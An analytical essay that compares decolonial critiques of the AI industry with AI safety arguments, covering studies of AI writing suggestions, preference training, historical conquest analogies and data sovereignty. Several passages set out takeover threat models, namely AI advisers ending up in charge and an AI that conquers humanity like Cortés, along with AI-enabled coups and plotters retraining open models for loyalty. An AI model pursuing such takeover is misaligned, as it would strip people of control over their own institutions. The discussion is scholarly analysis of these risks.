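*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested the decolonial worry with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered to finish the sentence whenever they paused. The rest wrote unaided.

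The AI suggestions made both groups more productive. The Americans gained more, even though they accepted only 19% of the suggestions and the Indians accepted 25%. Indians who had AI help also wrote more like Americans. For example, they favored Western foods more and described their own dishes and festivals somewhat as a Western visitor might.

The groups were small. Because every suggestion came from a model with a Western slant, the experiment could not distinguish a pull towards the West from a pull towards whatever the model suggests. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language, asking for a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. The employees wrote one email without AI,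 one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, hedges, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

Without AI, the Japanese emails were more deferential. With AI, both groups wrote more like the draft, and each group's writing changed most when the draft's style was foreign to it.

| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the deferential draft |
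|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Much of this follows from how little people edited. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the average final email came from the draft. If a writer keeps a share *r* of a draft that scores *d*, and her own style scores *b*, her email should shift by roughly *r*(*d* − *b*). For example, if her own style scores 2 and she keeps 90% of the draft, a draft that scores 3 shifts her email by 0.9, and one that scores 8 shifts it by 5.4. A reluctance to rewrite is enough to explain the pattern, even if writers have no special susceptibility to foreign styles.

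Ordinary use would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers picked the pairs of drafts that differed most in style and left out people who chose not to generate a draft in both tasks. Leaving those people out removed 36% of the eligible Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write what they really felt or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

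Sakai and colleagues suggest that the effect may extend beyond populations shaped by colonial power. Their results support this, because the drafts changed American emails as readily as Japanese ones. The mechanism is therefore not colonial, though colonial power may still influence who supplies the default. While preparing the drafts, the researchers found that all three models they used, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese employee therefore gets a draft already partly adapted to her, but an Indian employee who writes to her boss in English, a language that British rule brought to Indian offices, may get the American version. Nobody has tested this explanation, which is an inference from the two experiments together.

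Styles can also be ranked within a rich country. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language software treated non-standard varieties of English, including features of African American English, as faults to correct. Quijano's concept of coloniality describes this kind of ranking.

Researchers disagree about what causes the drift towards Western norms. *Default Lock-In* argues that it is an economic equilibrium sustained by the unequal distribution of compute, and that more diverse training data would leave the cause in place. This is plausible for writing tools built into email programs, since users cannot retrain them and the vendor has little reason to pay for many versions. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because anyone with modest compute can adapt an open-weight model to a local style, and the models' responses to Japanese prompts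 show that one model can produce more than one style.

None of these experiments tests the fear of machine-made culture, because a person sent every email and the imagined reader was also a person. But the results make one step of that argument more credible, because people adopted whatever style the machine offered and mostly didn't change it. If AI systems developed a style that belonged to no human culture, people might well adopt that too. Researchers could look for such a style by letting AI systems answer one another's emails over many rounds and measuring whether the writing moves away from that of every human group.

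Sakai and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt to each user's way of communicating. This would largely address the decolonial worry about Western defaults, but it would do little about the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, because even if an assistant's emails were perfectly Japanese in style, a machine would still be writing them in place of a person.

### Whose preferences does a model learn?

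Zhang and Lu argue in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that developers would not remove the Western slant just by asking a wider range of people what they want. They criticize the common method of training a model on human preferences. Workers see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring model to thousands of these choices, then trains the AI to give answers that score highly.

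In the usual version, the chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose 80 of 100 workers prefer a direct refusal and 20 prefer a deferential one. The direct refusal then scores about 1.4 points higher. The scores don't record who the 20 were or why they disagreed, and training for a high score pushes the model to write direct refusals for everybody.

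A developer can repair this by fitting a separate score for each group. Zhang and Lu also object to this, because it treats a category such as "Global South users" as if its members all wanted the same thing. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same city may have very different experiences of AI.

Their deeper objection is that inequality shapes preferences before anyone records them. If the 20 workers had learned at school that their own way of refusing sounds unprofessional, they might choose the direct answer too, and the data would show complete agreement. Zhang and Lu use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the way such hierarchies of knowledge and labour carry over into AI systems. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues similarly concede that people's wants are largely a product of their culture, but they think it is still possible to study which cultural patterns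 are good for people.

Some of Zhang and Lu's evidence is beside the point. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring system wrongly singled out immigrant families, some with ties to former Dutch colonies. This was a grave injustice, but the system wasn't trained on aggregated preferences. Their discussion of labour is more relevant. The workers who read violent and toxic text so that a model can learn what to avoid have no say in what the developer asks them to judge.

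Instead of aggregation, Zhang and Lu want authority to go to the people most exposed to harm from AI, with attention to their working conditions and dependence on platforms as well as their nationality. They also want solidarity between people in different countries who face the same risks. This would give content moderators a real say, which is better than just counting their clicks. But exposed groups can disagree. For example, a moderator may want a model to refuse violent material that a human rights investigator needs it to analyse. Someone would have to weigh their claims against each other, which is still aggregation, though under different rules. Their objection to aggregation is a good reason to distrust any developer who says that a model reflects "human values", but it doesn't yet provide a method for training a model.

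### Holding both concerns

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, a letter on Church teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. According to Couldry and Mejias, the Pope used the word "colonialism" to describe the AI industry's power, warning of corporate domination of the world. The encyclical's declared subject is every human being, but "colonialism" draws attention to particular victims. The word is a striking choice for a pope, given that the Requerimiento demanded submission to the Church, though his use of it does not answer Slobodian's objections to the term.

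*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* combines the concerns in much more detail. Its 25 authors include Timcke, who applies dependency theory to AI, and Abungu, who works on existential risk. They distinguish immediate risks from remote and possibly catastrophic ones, and organise African examples under the headings of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments. The examples of malicious use include altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election. Under systemic risks, they discuss a chatbot that took over customer queries at the telecoms company MTN, and fear that automation will let firms in rich countries do without African workers altogether.

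The safety half of the agenda covers less than its terms suggest. Under a heading about "loss of control", it discusses armed groups that might hijack military AI and mercenaries who use it without oversight. In both cases, people lose control to other people. The agenda gives less attention to AI systems with goals of their own and to humanity as a whole gradually losing influence.

The agenda connects the two concerns best in its discussion of compute. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. The agenda calls this "computational poverty" and argues that it forces African countries to depend on foreign AI. It also argues that this makes it hard for African researchers to test what the most capable models can do, which is a large part of a safety institute's work. A country that can't run such tests has to rely on a foreign developer's claims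 about whether a model is safe.

The concerns do not always lead to the same policy. According to the paper, local developers can make results more accurate and less biased by adapting open models to African data, but groups such as Boko Haram could use open-source tools for propaganda and to hide their identities. A government that wants less dependence therefore has reason both to welcome open models and to worry about who else will download them.

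## Which actors are dangerous?

Both sides compare AI with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, but they disagree about who the conquistadors are. Couldry and Mejias say they are technology companies. In Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) and Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels for AI far more capable than people, the conquistador is an AI system that takes over from people. Other safety writers worry more about humans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, warns that just five companies control the models people increasingly rely on. Five seems too low now that several other companies publish strong open-weight models, but only a few can build the very best ones.

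| Possible danger | Decolonial critics and dependency theorists | Safety writers |
|---|---|---|
| US technology companies | Hao, Kwet and Birhane: they take data and labour and control infrastructure | *The AI Risk Spectrum*: a few companies control models that everyone needs |
| The US and Chinese states | Kwet names the United States; Couldry and Mejias add China | Forethought: a head of state could use AI to seize power |
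| Local elites | Cardoso and Faletto: they share the gains with foreign companies | Seldom discussed, except as possible coup leaders |
| A small group inside a company or government | Couldry and Mejias: "extractive elites" | Forethought: leaders of AI projects, or officers with loyal AI |
| AI systems themselves | Seldom discussed, except as tools of their owners | Kokotajlo and Miller: AI could conquer humanity |
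| No one in particular | Prebisch: wages and prices move against the periphery | Kulveit and colleagues: companies and states follow their incentives |

Decolonial critics and AI safety writers name nearly all the same actors as dangerous. The main division seems to be between writers who blame structures and writers who blame people, though this is an inference from reading the texts together. In Prebisch's account of the coffee trade, the growers could be poor without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues likewise explain how humans could lose influence without anyone plotting it. Hao and Forethought, by contrast, start with people who want power.

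### Explanations that mix the two

The division is less clear than it appears in the table. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment can happen without any deliberate scheme by AI systems, but people may still scheme. They point out that AI companies have a financial reason to resist regulation, and that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco executives were following incentives, but they were also identifiable people who knew what they were doing. The paper also allows that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", in which case the systems could be dangerous actors too.

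Forethought names possible plotters but gives a structural explanation of why a plot could succeed. If AI removes one president's need for helpers, it does so for every later president too. Davidson also suggests that people who doubt that AI will turn against humanity might still support slower development because of the risk of coups. Slower development would change the conditions for everyone, no matter who the plotter is.

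Critics of the companies also combine explanations about powerful actors with explanations about incentives and competition. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* says the belief that bigger models are better "lines up neatly with the incentives of Big Tech", which owns most of the computing power and data. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites scholars who see AI companies as a new form of empire, but it also quotes the International AI Safety Report on how competitive pressure may lead companies and governments to neglect risk. It proposes that technology workers organise to influence their employers. That proposal fits well with the argument about coups, because it depends on companies still needing people who can refuse.

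Writers who blame identifiable actors also disagree about which ones. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, Atal describes technology billionaires as would-be sovereigns who capture governments. Taggart and Schindler, in the same collection, stress how governments use companies for national security. They note that Apple tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing by moving some production to India and Vietnam, and that the Trump administration rebuked it for not moving production to the United States. It is hard to describe a company as an empire if a president can discipline it in this way.

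OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to separate explanations based on personal ambition from structural ones. *The New Colonialism*, Washington Socialist's review of Hao's book, recounts that OpenAI began as a check on corporate power and rogue AI. Its executives then decided they wanted to lead the field, and set up a profit-making arm to attract the money and staff they needed. This may be a case of ambitious people abandoning their mission. But if an organisation founded to resist the race had to join it to have any influence, this is also good evidence for the structural account.

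Jedlička thinks that structural accounts attribute too much power to technology. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The image is a useful reminder that every contract is someone's decision. It applies less well to the situation Kulveit's group describes, in which rivals are already adopting the technology and anyone who doesn't goes bankrupt.

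### Conquistadors and settlers

Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that a small force can defeat a much larger one without overwhelming superiority, and that an AI would therefore not need godlike powers to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. His expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him, yet he took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who also had guns. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and more experience of strategy and diplomacy.

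He acknowledges that he is not a historian. When readers objected that smallpox had contributed much to the conquests in the Americas, he added a caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His answer about disease is good, since disease played no part in Afonso's victories. But his claim that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Afonso also failed to capture Aden in 1513.

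Spaniards made up only roughly 1% of the force in Cortés's final assault on the Aztecs, by Kokotajlo's figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. Many of the allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo applies the comparison to AI by imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

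Decolonial critics use the same conquests to make a claim about causes. Couldry and Mejias argue that the conquest of the Americas began a process that still affects who profits from data. Their argument would be weaker if a historian showed that colonial rule did not contribute to today's data industry. That finding would not affect Kokotajlo's argument, which only requires the conquests to resemble a possible AI takeover. Evidence that Cortés won through luck would mainly weaken Kokotajlo's argument.

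The victims also differ between the two uses. Miller compares humanity's position under a superior AI with that of Aboriginal Australians under British settlers, who treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. In this comparison, everyone is colonised, including the descendants of the settlers and the owners of AI companies. A critic could fairly object that the analogy relies on the suffering of particular peoples but then leaves them out. That objection doesn't make an AI takeover any less likely, though.

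Miller's catalogue also includes Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Miller treats this as a small preview of an AI that people can no longer remove. A critic such as Hao would worry about a chief executive whose board can't remove him even without such an AI.

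### The East India Company in Bengal

The British East India Company suits this comparison better than Cortés does, because it was a company with shareholders and directors. Miller uses it to show how an organisation with narrow commercial goals can gradually come to govern. The political scientist Allison Stanger uses it to criticise AI companies and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. She warns that democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025). Like the safety writers, she fears an irreversible loss.

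Stanger, in an account that The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reprints in part, writes that the royal charter of 1600 let the Company trade, set up posts, negotiate with rulers and defend its interests, and "nothing more". By 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. But the Company was more than a trader that slowly outgrew its charter. A new charter in 1661 allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers, and in the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire and lost. The historian Philip Stern argues that it had acted as a government in its own settlements since the seventeenth century, with courts, taxes and soldiers.

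In 1756, Siraj-ud-daulah, the new nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive, who retook it and then joined a plot to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army many times larger. UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* explains that the plotters had decided the outcome in advance and says that most of the nawab's soldiers had taken bribes. Histories of the battle more often say that Mir Jafar and two other commanders held their troops back.

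Historians still argue about who was behind the plot. P. J. Marshall and others emphasise the nawab's enemies at court, including the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal. Sushil Chaudhury argues that the British organised it. Some of the Company's men had considered an attack earlier. Weapons and Warfare says that a previous nawab, Alivardi, demanded 300,000 rupees from the Company in 1752 to help pay for his army, and that Robert Orme, a Company official, suggested to Clive that somebody should beat "the old dog".

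Clive only partly exceeded his instructions. The directors in London had not ordered a conquest, and a letter to India took about half a year. Britain Express even says that the Company became a territorial power without planning to. But the council in Madras had advised an alliance with anyone in Bengal who disliked the nawab or had a claim to his throne, and Clive's superiors had given him a good deal of freedom. For safety writers, Cortés is a better example of an agent that escaped its orders.

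Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers large sums, including £234,000 to Clive. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, and later went to war with Mir Qasim when he resisted. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company had needed Mir Jafar to win a battle, but with its own revenue and a growing army it hardly needed a nawab. The safety argument about people who stop being needed fits Mir Jafar well, although he was one of the most powerful men in Bengal.

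The East India Company's army had more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak, according to Common Dreams, which takes the figure from an August 2026 article by the historian William Dalrymple. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) therefore can't be right that the Company governed India through the dependence of local leaders and not through military conquest. But most of the soldiers were Indian, so the army itself depended on local people.

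The worst harm of the East India Company's early rule in Bengal was a famine that nobody seems to have intended. It killed more than a million people in 1769 and 1770, and perhaps several million. Company officials kept demanding taxes, and in 1771 they collected more than they had before the famine. A drought, the tax system and identifiable officials all contributed to the harm. The officials share the blame, although equally dutiful replacements might have collected the same taxes.

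Britain took a century to remove the Company from power. Dalrymple writes that about 40% of members of Parliament were shareholders. After a rebellion in 1857 that began among the Company's Indian soldiers, the British government took over its territory and army. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", even ones with armies. But Indians remained under foreign rule, and a famine under direct British rule in 1876–78 killed more than five million people. The colonial relationship outlasted the Company, which supports the structural side.

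The rebellion supports Forethought's argument, because the Company could not rule without soldiers and its soldiers turned on it. A company with an army of obedient machines would not have that weakness. Dalrymple acknowledges that today's technology companies have no armies. He adds that in June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI officers in a new reserve unit, but this does not give their firms anything like the Company's own army of 200,000 men.

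*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. Those means failed in Bengal because the people who suffered had no vote in the Parliament that could have corrected the East India Company, and many members of Parliament owned shares in it.

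### Compradors and creoles

Mir Jafar and the bankers resemble what later writers called compradors, meaning local intermediaries who profit from serving a foreign power or company. In The Ideas Letter, Slobodian argues that such intermediaries were central to empire because imperial governments delegated as much as they could to get the largest return for the smallest outlay. He thinks writers on data colonialism mistakenly treat these people as a passing detail of the first encounter, and that Cardoso and Faletto avoided this mistake.

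It is easier to accuse someone of being a comprador than to show that they are one. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how Meta's public policy team in Delhi grew within five years until it had its own plush office, and how nobody could work on technology policy in the city without feeling Big Tech's influence. An Indian official who favours Meta's position may be serving a foreign company, or may sincerely think that cheap services are good for India. The same difficulty arises with Chinese partners. In *Silicon Elsewhere*, reviewed in Positions Politics, Andrea Pollio studies Chinese companies and investors in Nairobi and sees room for "homegrown technologies" where others see only neocolonialism. A Kenyan firm that works with a Chinese supplier could become dependent on it, or could use it to get better terms from the Americans.

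If Slobodian is right, both sides' lists of dangerous actors leave people out. A critic who names only Californian companies omits the ministers and managers who sign the contracts. Safety writers tend to describe a takeover as a contest between AI and humanity, but Kokotajlo's version requires human partners who expect to benefit. Each partner might think the arrangement is safe, as Mir Jafar presumably did, because the AI, or the plotter who controls it, still needs help. Slobodian does not discuss takeover, so this application to AI is an inference.

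Slobodian's other figure, the creole, describes people in rich countries who are both exploited by technology companies and invested in them, often through their pensions. They could lose money if a government broke up the companies, as could the members of Parliament who owned shares in the East India Company when they had to decide what to do about it.

Shareholders can own most of a company without controlling it, however. Atal and colleagues point to the two kinds of shares common in technology companies, which let founders keep control after selling most of the business. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes per share, and pension funds own the other 85, with one vote per share. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, almost two-thirds, and can outvote the funds every time. So the creoles benefit, but they are hardly dangerous actors.

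Most small shareholders already share in a company's gains without making any of its decisions, which gives some reason to doubt Davidson's view that owners of capital would stay in charge of an automated economy.

Slobodian hopes that people who see themselves as digital creoles will claim a share of the profits they help to create. He takes part of the idea from Benedict Anderson, who traced Latin American nationalism to creoles. The creoles of Spanish America, mainly people of European descent born in the colonies, won independence from Spain and in most places then ruled over Indigenous and Black people who gained much less from it. Quijano argued that colonial racial hierarchies outlasted independence in this way. American users might likewise win a share of Meta's profits without anything changing for a data labeller in Nairobi.

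### Does talk of dangerous AI protect the companies?

Hao argues that warnings about rogue AI help companies present themselves as the ones who should control it. The conquest analogies may help companies in another way, though this is an inference. If the AI is Cortés, the company that built it is a victim like the rest of humanity, and so would not be expected to pay compensation.

A safety writer can reply that danger increases a maker's responsibility and doesn't excuse the harm. Forethought's report also lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among possible coup plotters, so it doesn't shield them from suspicion. Others have applied the report to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing let organisations that maintain important software use its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a post on LessWrong, argues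 that the announcement turned the report's warning into a present danger. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the project has benefits, because a plotter would find it harder to disrupt well-defended infrastructure. Both readings are reasonable, since a company has to withhold a powerful tool from most people to give defenders a head start.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition is some evidence against the charge that fear of catastrophe simply serves AI companies. If it did, they should have welcomed the bill. But Anthropic was more favorable to the bill after obtaining amendments, and a critic can still say that companies like the fear and dislike only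 the resulting rules.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms such as bias. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the claim that the public can fear only one thing at a time. The experiments do not show how regulators divide their staff or how donors divide their money, which are both more limited than people's capacity for worry.

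The opposite charge is that critics who watch the companies will miss harm that no company intends. If every firm replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, people could be disempowered without any firm planning it. Dependency theorists can reply that Prebisch explained unintended harm decades before this debate about AI. Writers who speak of empires can best reply on practical grounds. A court can act against a company, for example by ordering Meta to pay its moderators, but not against competition itself, and somebody usually profits from even an unintended harm and could afford to repair it. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible, though doing so may not stop the harm if every other company is under the same pressure.

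Researchers could gather better evidence on both charges. To test whether fear of catastrophe protects companies, they could compare governments that set up AI safety bodies with similar governments that did not, and check whether the first group then did less about labour conditions and data protection. To test whether it matters who runs a company, they could compare AI companies with different kinds of owners, such as a founder with most of the votes, a nonprofit board and a state-backed fund. If all of them replaced their moderators at about the same speed once the software was good enough, the structural writers would be right that owners hardly matter, whereas large differences would mean that owners matter a great deal.

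## Would decolonial remedies reduce the risks safety writers fear?

Most decolonial remedies change who owns AI or who decides how a country uses it. They could help a great deal if the danger comes from a few American companies, but much less if owners of every kind have the same reasons to replace people. To satisfy safety writers, a remedy would have to address their worries that institutions will stop needing people, that a few people will seize power, and that rivals will race to build dangerous AI or criminals will misuse it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the decolonial proposals would address these worries, so any answer is an inference.

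### Delinking

Samir Amin, an Egyptian economist, complained that people had come to use his word "delinking" to mean economic isolation. In *A Note on the Concept of Delinking* (1984), he explained that he wanted a country to choose its investments by its own measure of what is worthwhile rather than by world prices. The country would still import the minerals and machines it lacked, but only as a "necessary evil".

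Amin's example is a country where 80% of people live in the countryside. At world prices, each city worker seems to produce three times as much as each rural one, so planners who trust those prices favour the cities. Under his alternative, delinking, the government sets prices so that a year's work earns about the same in both places. He projected both strategies over ten years and assumed that national income would grow by 4.9% a year in each. With delinking, consumption per head rises by 2% a year for everyone. Without it, middle-class incomes grow by 6.6% a year, while workers' incomes per head hardly grow. Amin called the models illustrative. Most economists would dispute his assumption of equal growth, since governments that set prices often waste resources.

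Amin's rule could give a government a reason to keep people in jobs that AI could do. Suppose a benefits office can employ 100 clerks at $3,000 a year each or rent a foreign AI service for $50,000 a year. The AI would save the office $250,000. But if the clerks would otherwise have no work, the country gives up nothing by employing them, whereas it must earn the $50,000 abroad. A planner who followed Amin could therefore keep the clerks, and the office would still have staff who might refuse an unlawful order. Amin did not discuss AI, so this is an inference.

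But the planner would need a lot of power. In Amin's scheme, the state collects the economy's surplus and distributes it. He admitted that this could produce a new ruling class, though he expected less inequality than under capitalism. Amin modelled his "national popular states" on Mao's idea of people's democracies (Nederveen Pieterse, 1994, *Delinking or Globalisation*). In Mao's China, one party controlled the surplus, and its policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961.

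In *What is delinking?*, Hickel proposes that poorer countries today buy less from the core and more from each other and China, nationalise their main export industries, and guarantee everyone a public job. The public jobs would keep people paid if AI took their old ones, but would give them little leverage, because a government that creates work for the workers' benefit loses little when they strike. Hickel also expects violent resistance from the core and recommends regional defence alliances like the one between Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. Soldiers seized power in all three countries between 2020 and 2023, so anyone worried about AI-enabled coups would hesitate to give such governments military AI that obeys their orders.

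### Data sovereignty and digital nationalism

Data sovereignty means a country or community decides who may use its people's data. Localisation is a stricter version that requires companies to store the data inside the country. In The Ideas Letter, Slobodian gives the example of Brazil, which has recently promoted localisation and home-built data centres and forced Elon Musk's social network X to obey its courts. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X because it had ignored orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied and was back within six weeks.

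Brazil had this leverage because X wanted to keep its roughly 20 million Brazilian users. But the order also cut off those users, and the court threatened fines of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who got around the block. A president who controlled the courts could use the same power against an opposition newspaper.

Smaller countries may have to bargain such powers away. In *Digital Bandung*, Musavuli (2025) describes a trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025. The agreement commits Malaysia to letting data cross "trusted borders" and forbids digital taxes that discriminate against American companies.

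Slobodian gives two reasons why critics of the technology companies rarely call for digital nationalism. The first is that the governments that have controlled the internet most effectively are authoritarian. China's Great Firewall kept out foreign political influence and helped companies such as Baidu and Alibaba grow, but the Communist Party also used it to protect its own rule. The second comes from Quijano's tradition, which holds that formal independence did not deliver the freedom it promised. On that view, corrupt or power-hungry elites could take over a nationalised data industry and leave everyone else no better off.

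Data localisation would protect a journalist from an American company but could expose her to her own government, because police can easily get data from a server in the capital. This concern is the closest that decolonial thought comes to the safety argument about seizures of power. AI strengthens the concern, as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest.

### A digital non-aligned movement

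Kambale Musavuli, a technology policy strategist who specialises in Central and West Africa, proposes a "Digital Bandung". The name refers to the Bandung Conference of 1955, which brought together Asian and African governments, many newly independent, that wanted a say in a world divided between two superpowers. Members of the Digital Bandung would agree on common standards, negotiate with technology companies as a group, build regional data centres, and treat data as a national resource under public oversight. Musavuli points to an Amazon cloud failure in October 2025 that disrupted payments and other services on several continents, including Africa.

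A similar attempt failed in the 1970s and 1980s. Slobodian recalls that Latin American governments called for a New International Information Order to end industrial countries' control of cables, news agencies and television. Western governments and newspapers saw it as a licence for censorship. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency where much of the debate took place, at the end of 1984, and the proposal faded. Its supporters had little leverage. A bloc that included Congo, with its cobalt, and large markets such as India and Brazil would have more, but its members would also have more reasons to make separate deals.

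Such a bloc could bargain for safety as well as for money, although Musavuli doesn't propose this. For example, it could admit only models whose developers let the bloc's own experts test them. A partial precedent is the 1967 treaty in which Latin American governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. The treaty removed one region from the American and Soviet arms race, though it did not stop the race.

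### Does downloading a foreign model end dependency?

A bank in Nairobi that downloads an open-weight model can run it indefinitely. The developer can't raise the price or withdraw the service, and if the bank uses its own machines, no outside company sees its customers' data. Musavuli argues that open models, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen and some from OpenAI, let African researchers build tools for their own languages. He adds that this needs strong institutions, community involvement and public investment.

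The bank would still depend on foreigners in other ways. It needs chips, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones. If it has no suitable machines of its own, it must rent them, perhaps from an American cloud company. It can adapt the model with its own examples but can't rebuild it from scratch, because the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not published their training data. It must also wait for someone abroad to release the next version. Chinese companies are free to stop publishing their best models, and if they did, the bank's copy would become increasingly outdated.

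A country that downloads its AI would therefore still be dependent in dos Santos's sense. But the bank would be better off than before, because it could keep using the AI if the supplier left. Hickel thinks China supplies technology to the South on "much fairer terms" than the core does. That may be true of prices, but it doesn't make the buyer independent. Chinese models also tend to avoid subjects that China's government censors, although users can retrain them.

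Open models also weaken a small group's advantage in seizing power if that advantage comes from having a model nobody else can use. But they do not make everyone equally powerful, because a president with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 times as many copies as a newspaper with ten. A plotter could also retrain a downloaded model to be loyal to him, with no developer monitoring its use. Open models do not make institutions need people more either. A company that pays only for computing has a stronger reason to replace its clerks than one that also pays a licence fee.

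### Cheap open models in the hands of attackers

Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody else can switch off their copy. This protects the bank, but it also helps criminals. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly across several sectors since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were using automated tools that security experts had built to test their own defences. The agency said the tools were cheap to run when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

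*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the most prominent tool was Artex, which attackers had reportedly used against the European Commission the month before. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. These tools search thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and work faster than human attackers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, but the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. It said standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

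The warning is good evidence that open models help attackers, but it doesn't show how much. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers, and a ban on open models might push some of them to resellers. Even then, a company could close a reseller's account once it found it, whereas it can't recall a released model. The harm may also fall unevenly. Attackers who can test many organisations' defences with little effort will find the weakest ones, and hospitals in poor countries often have no security staff.

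A country could reasonably accept some extra risk of such attacks in return for independence, provided it paid for ordinary security. The decision would be very different for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because standard precautions would not contain a pandemic, and people in countries that gained nothing from the model would die too.

### National and regional AI

A country that trains, or at least runs, its own AI doesn't need anyone else's permission to use it. Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* recommends investing in grassroots innovation and using distributed computing, which spreads the work over many machines. This approach is affordable for adapting existing models, but it would not produce one that rivals the best. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Financing the AI Triad* that even large funding commitments could deepen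 inequality between countries and leave no lasting capacity behind if their governance is unclear. If foreign engineers build and run a data centre, for example, the host country still depends on them to operate it.

If several countries had strong AI, one government or company would find it harder to dominate the world, but a coup in at least one country could become more likely. Suppose each of ten countries with advanced AI independently has a 2% chance of an AI-enabled coup. The chance of at least one coup is then about 18%. If only one country has such AI, the chance is 2%, but whoever took over that country might be able to control all the others. People who care most about a permanent loss for humanity therefore have reason to prefer ten countries to one, though people who live in one of the ten might disagree.

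Dependence on a foreign developer can even protect citizens from their own government. An American developer that rents its model to a foreign ministry could cut off the service if a president used it to arrest the opposition. This protection is weak, because the developer may prefer to keep the customer or may not know about the arrests, but a state-owned model removes it, since no outside supplier could object.

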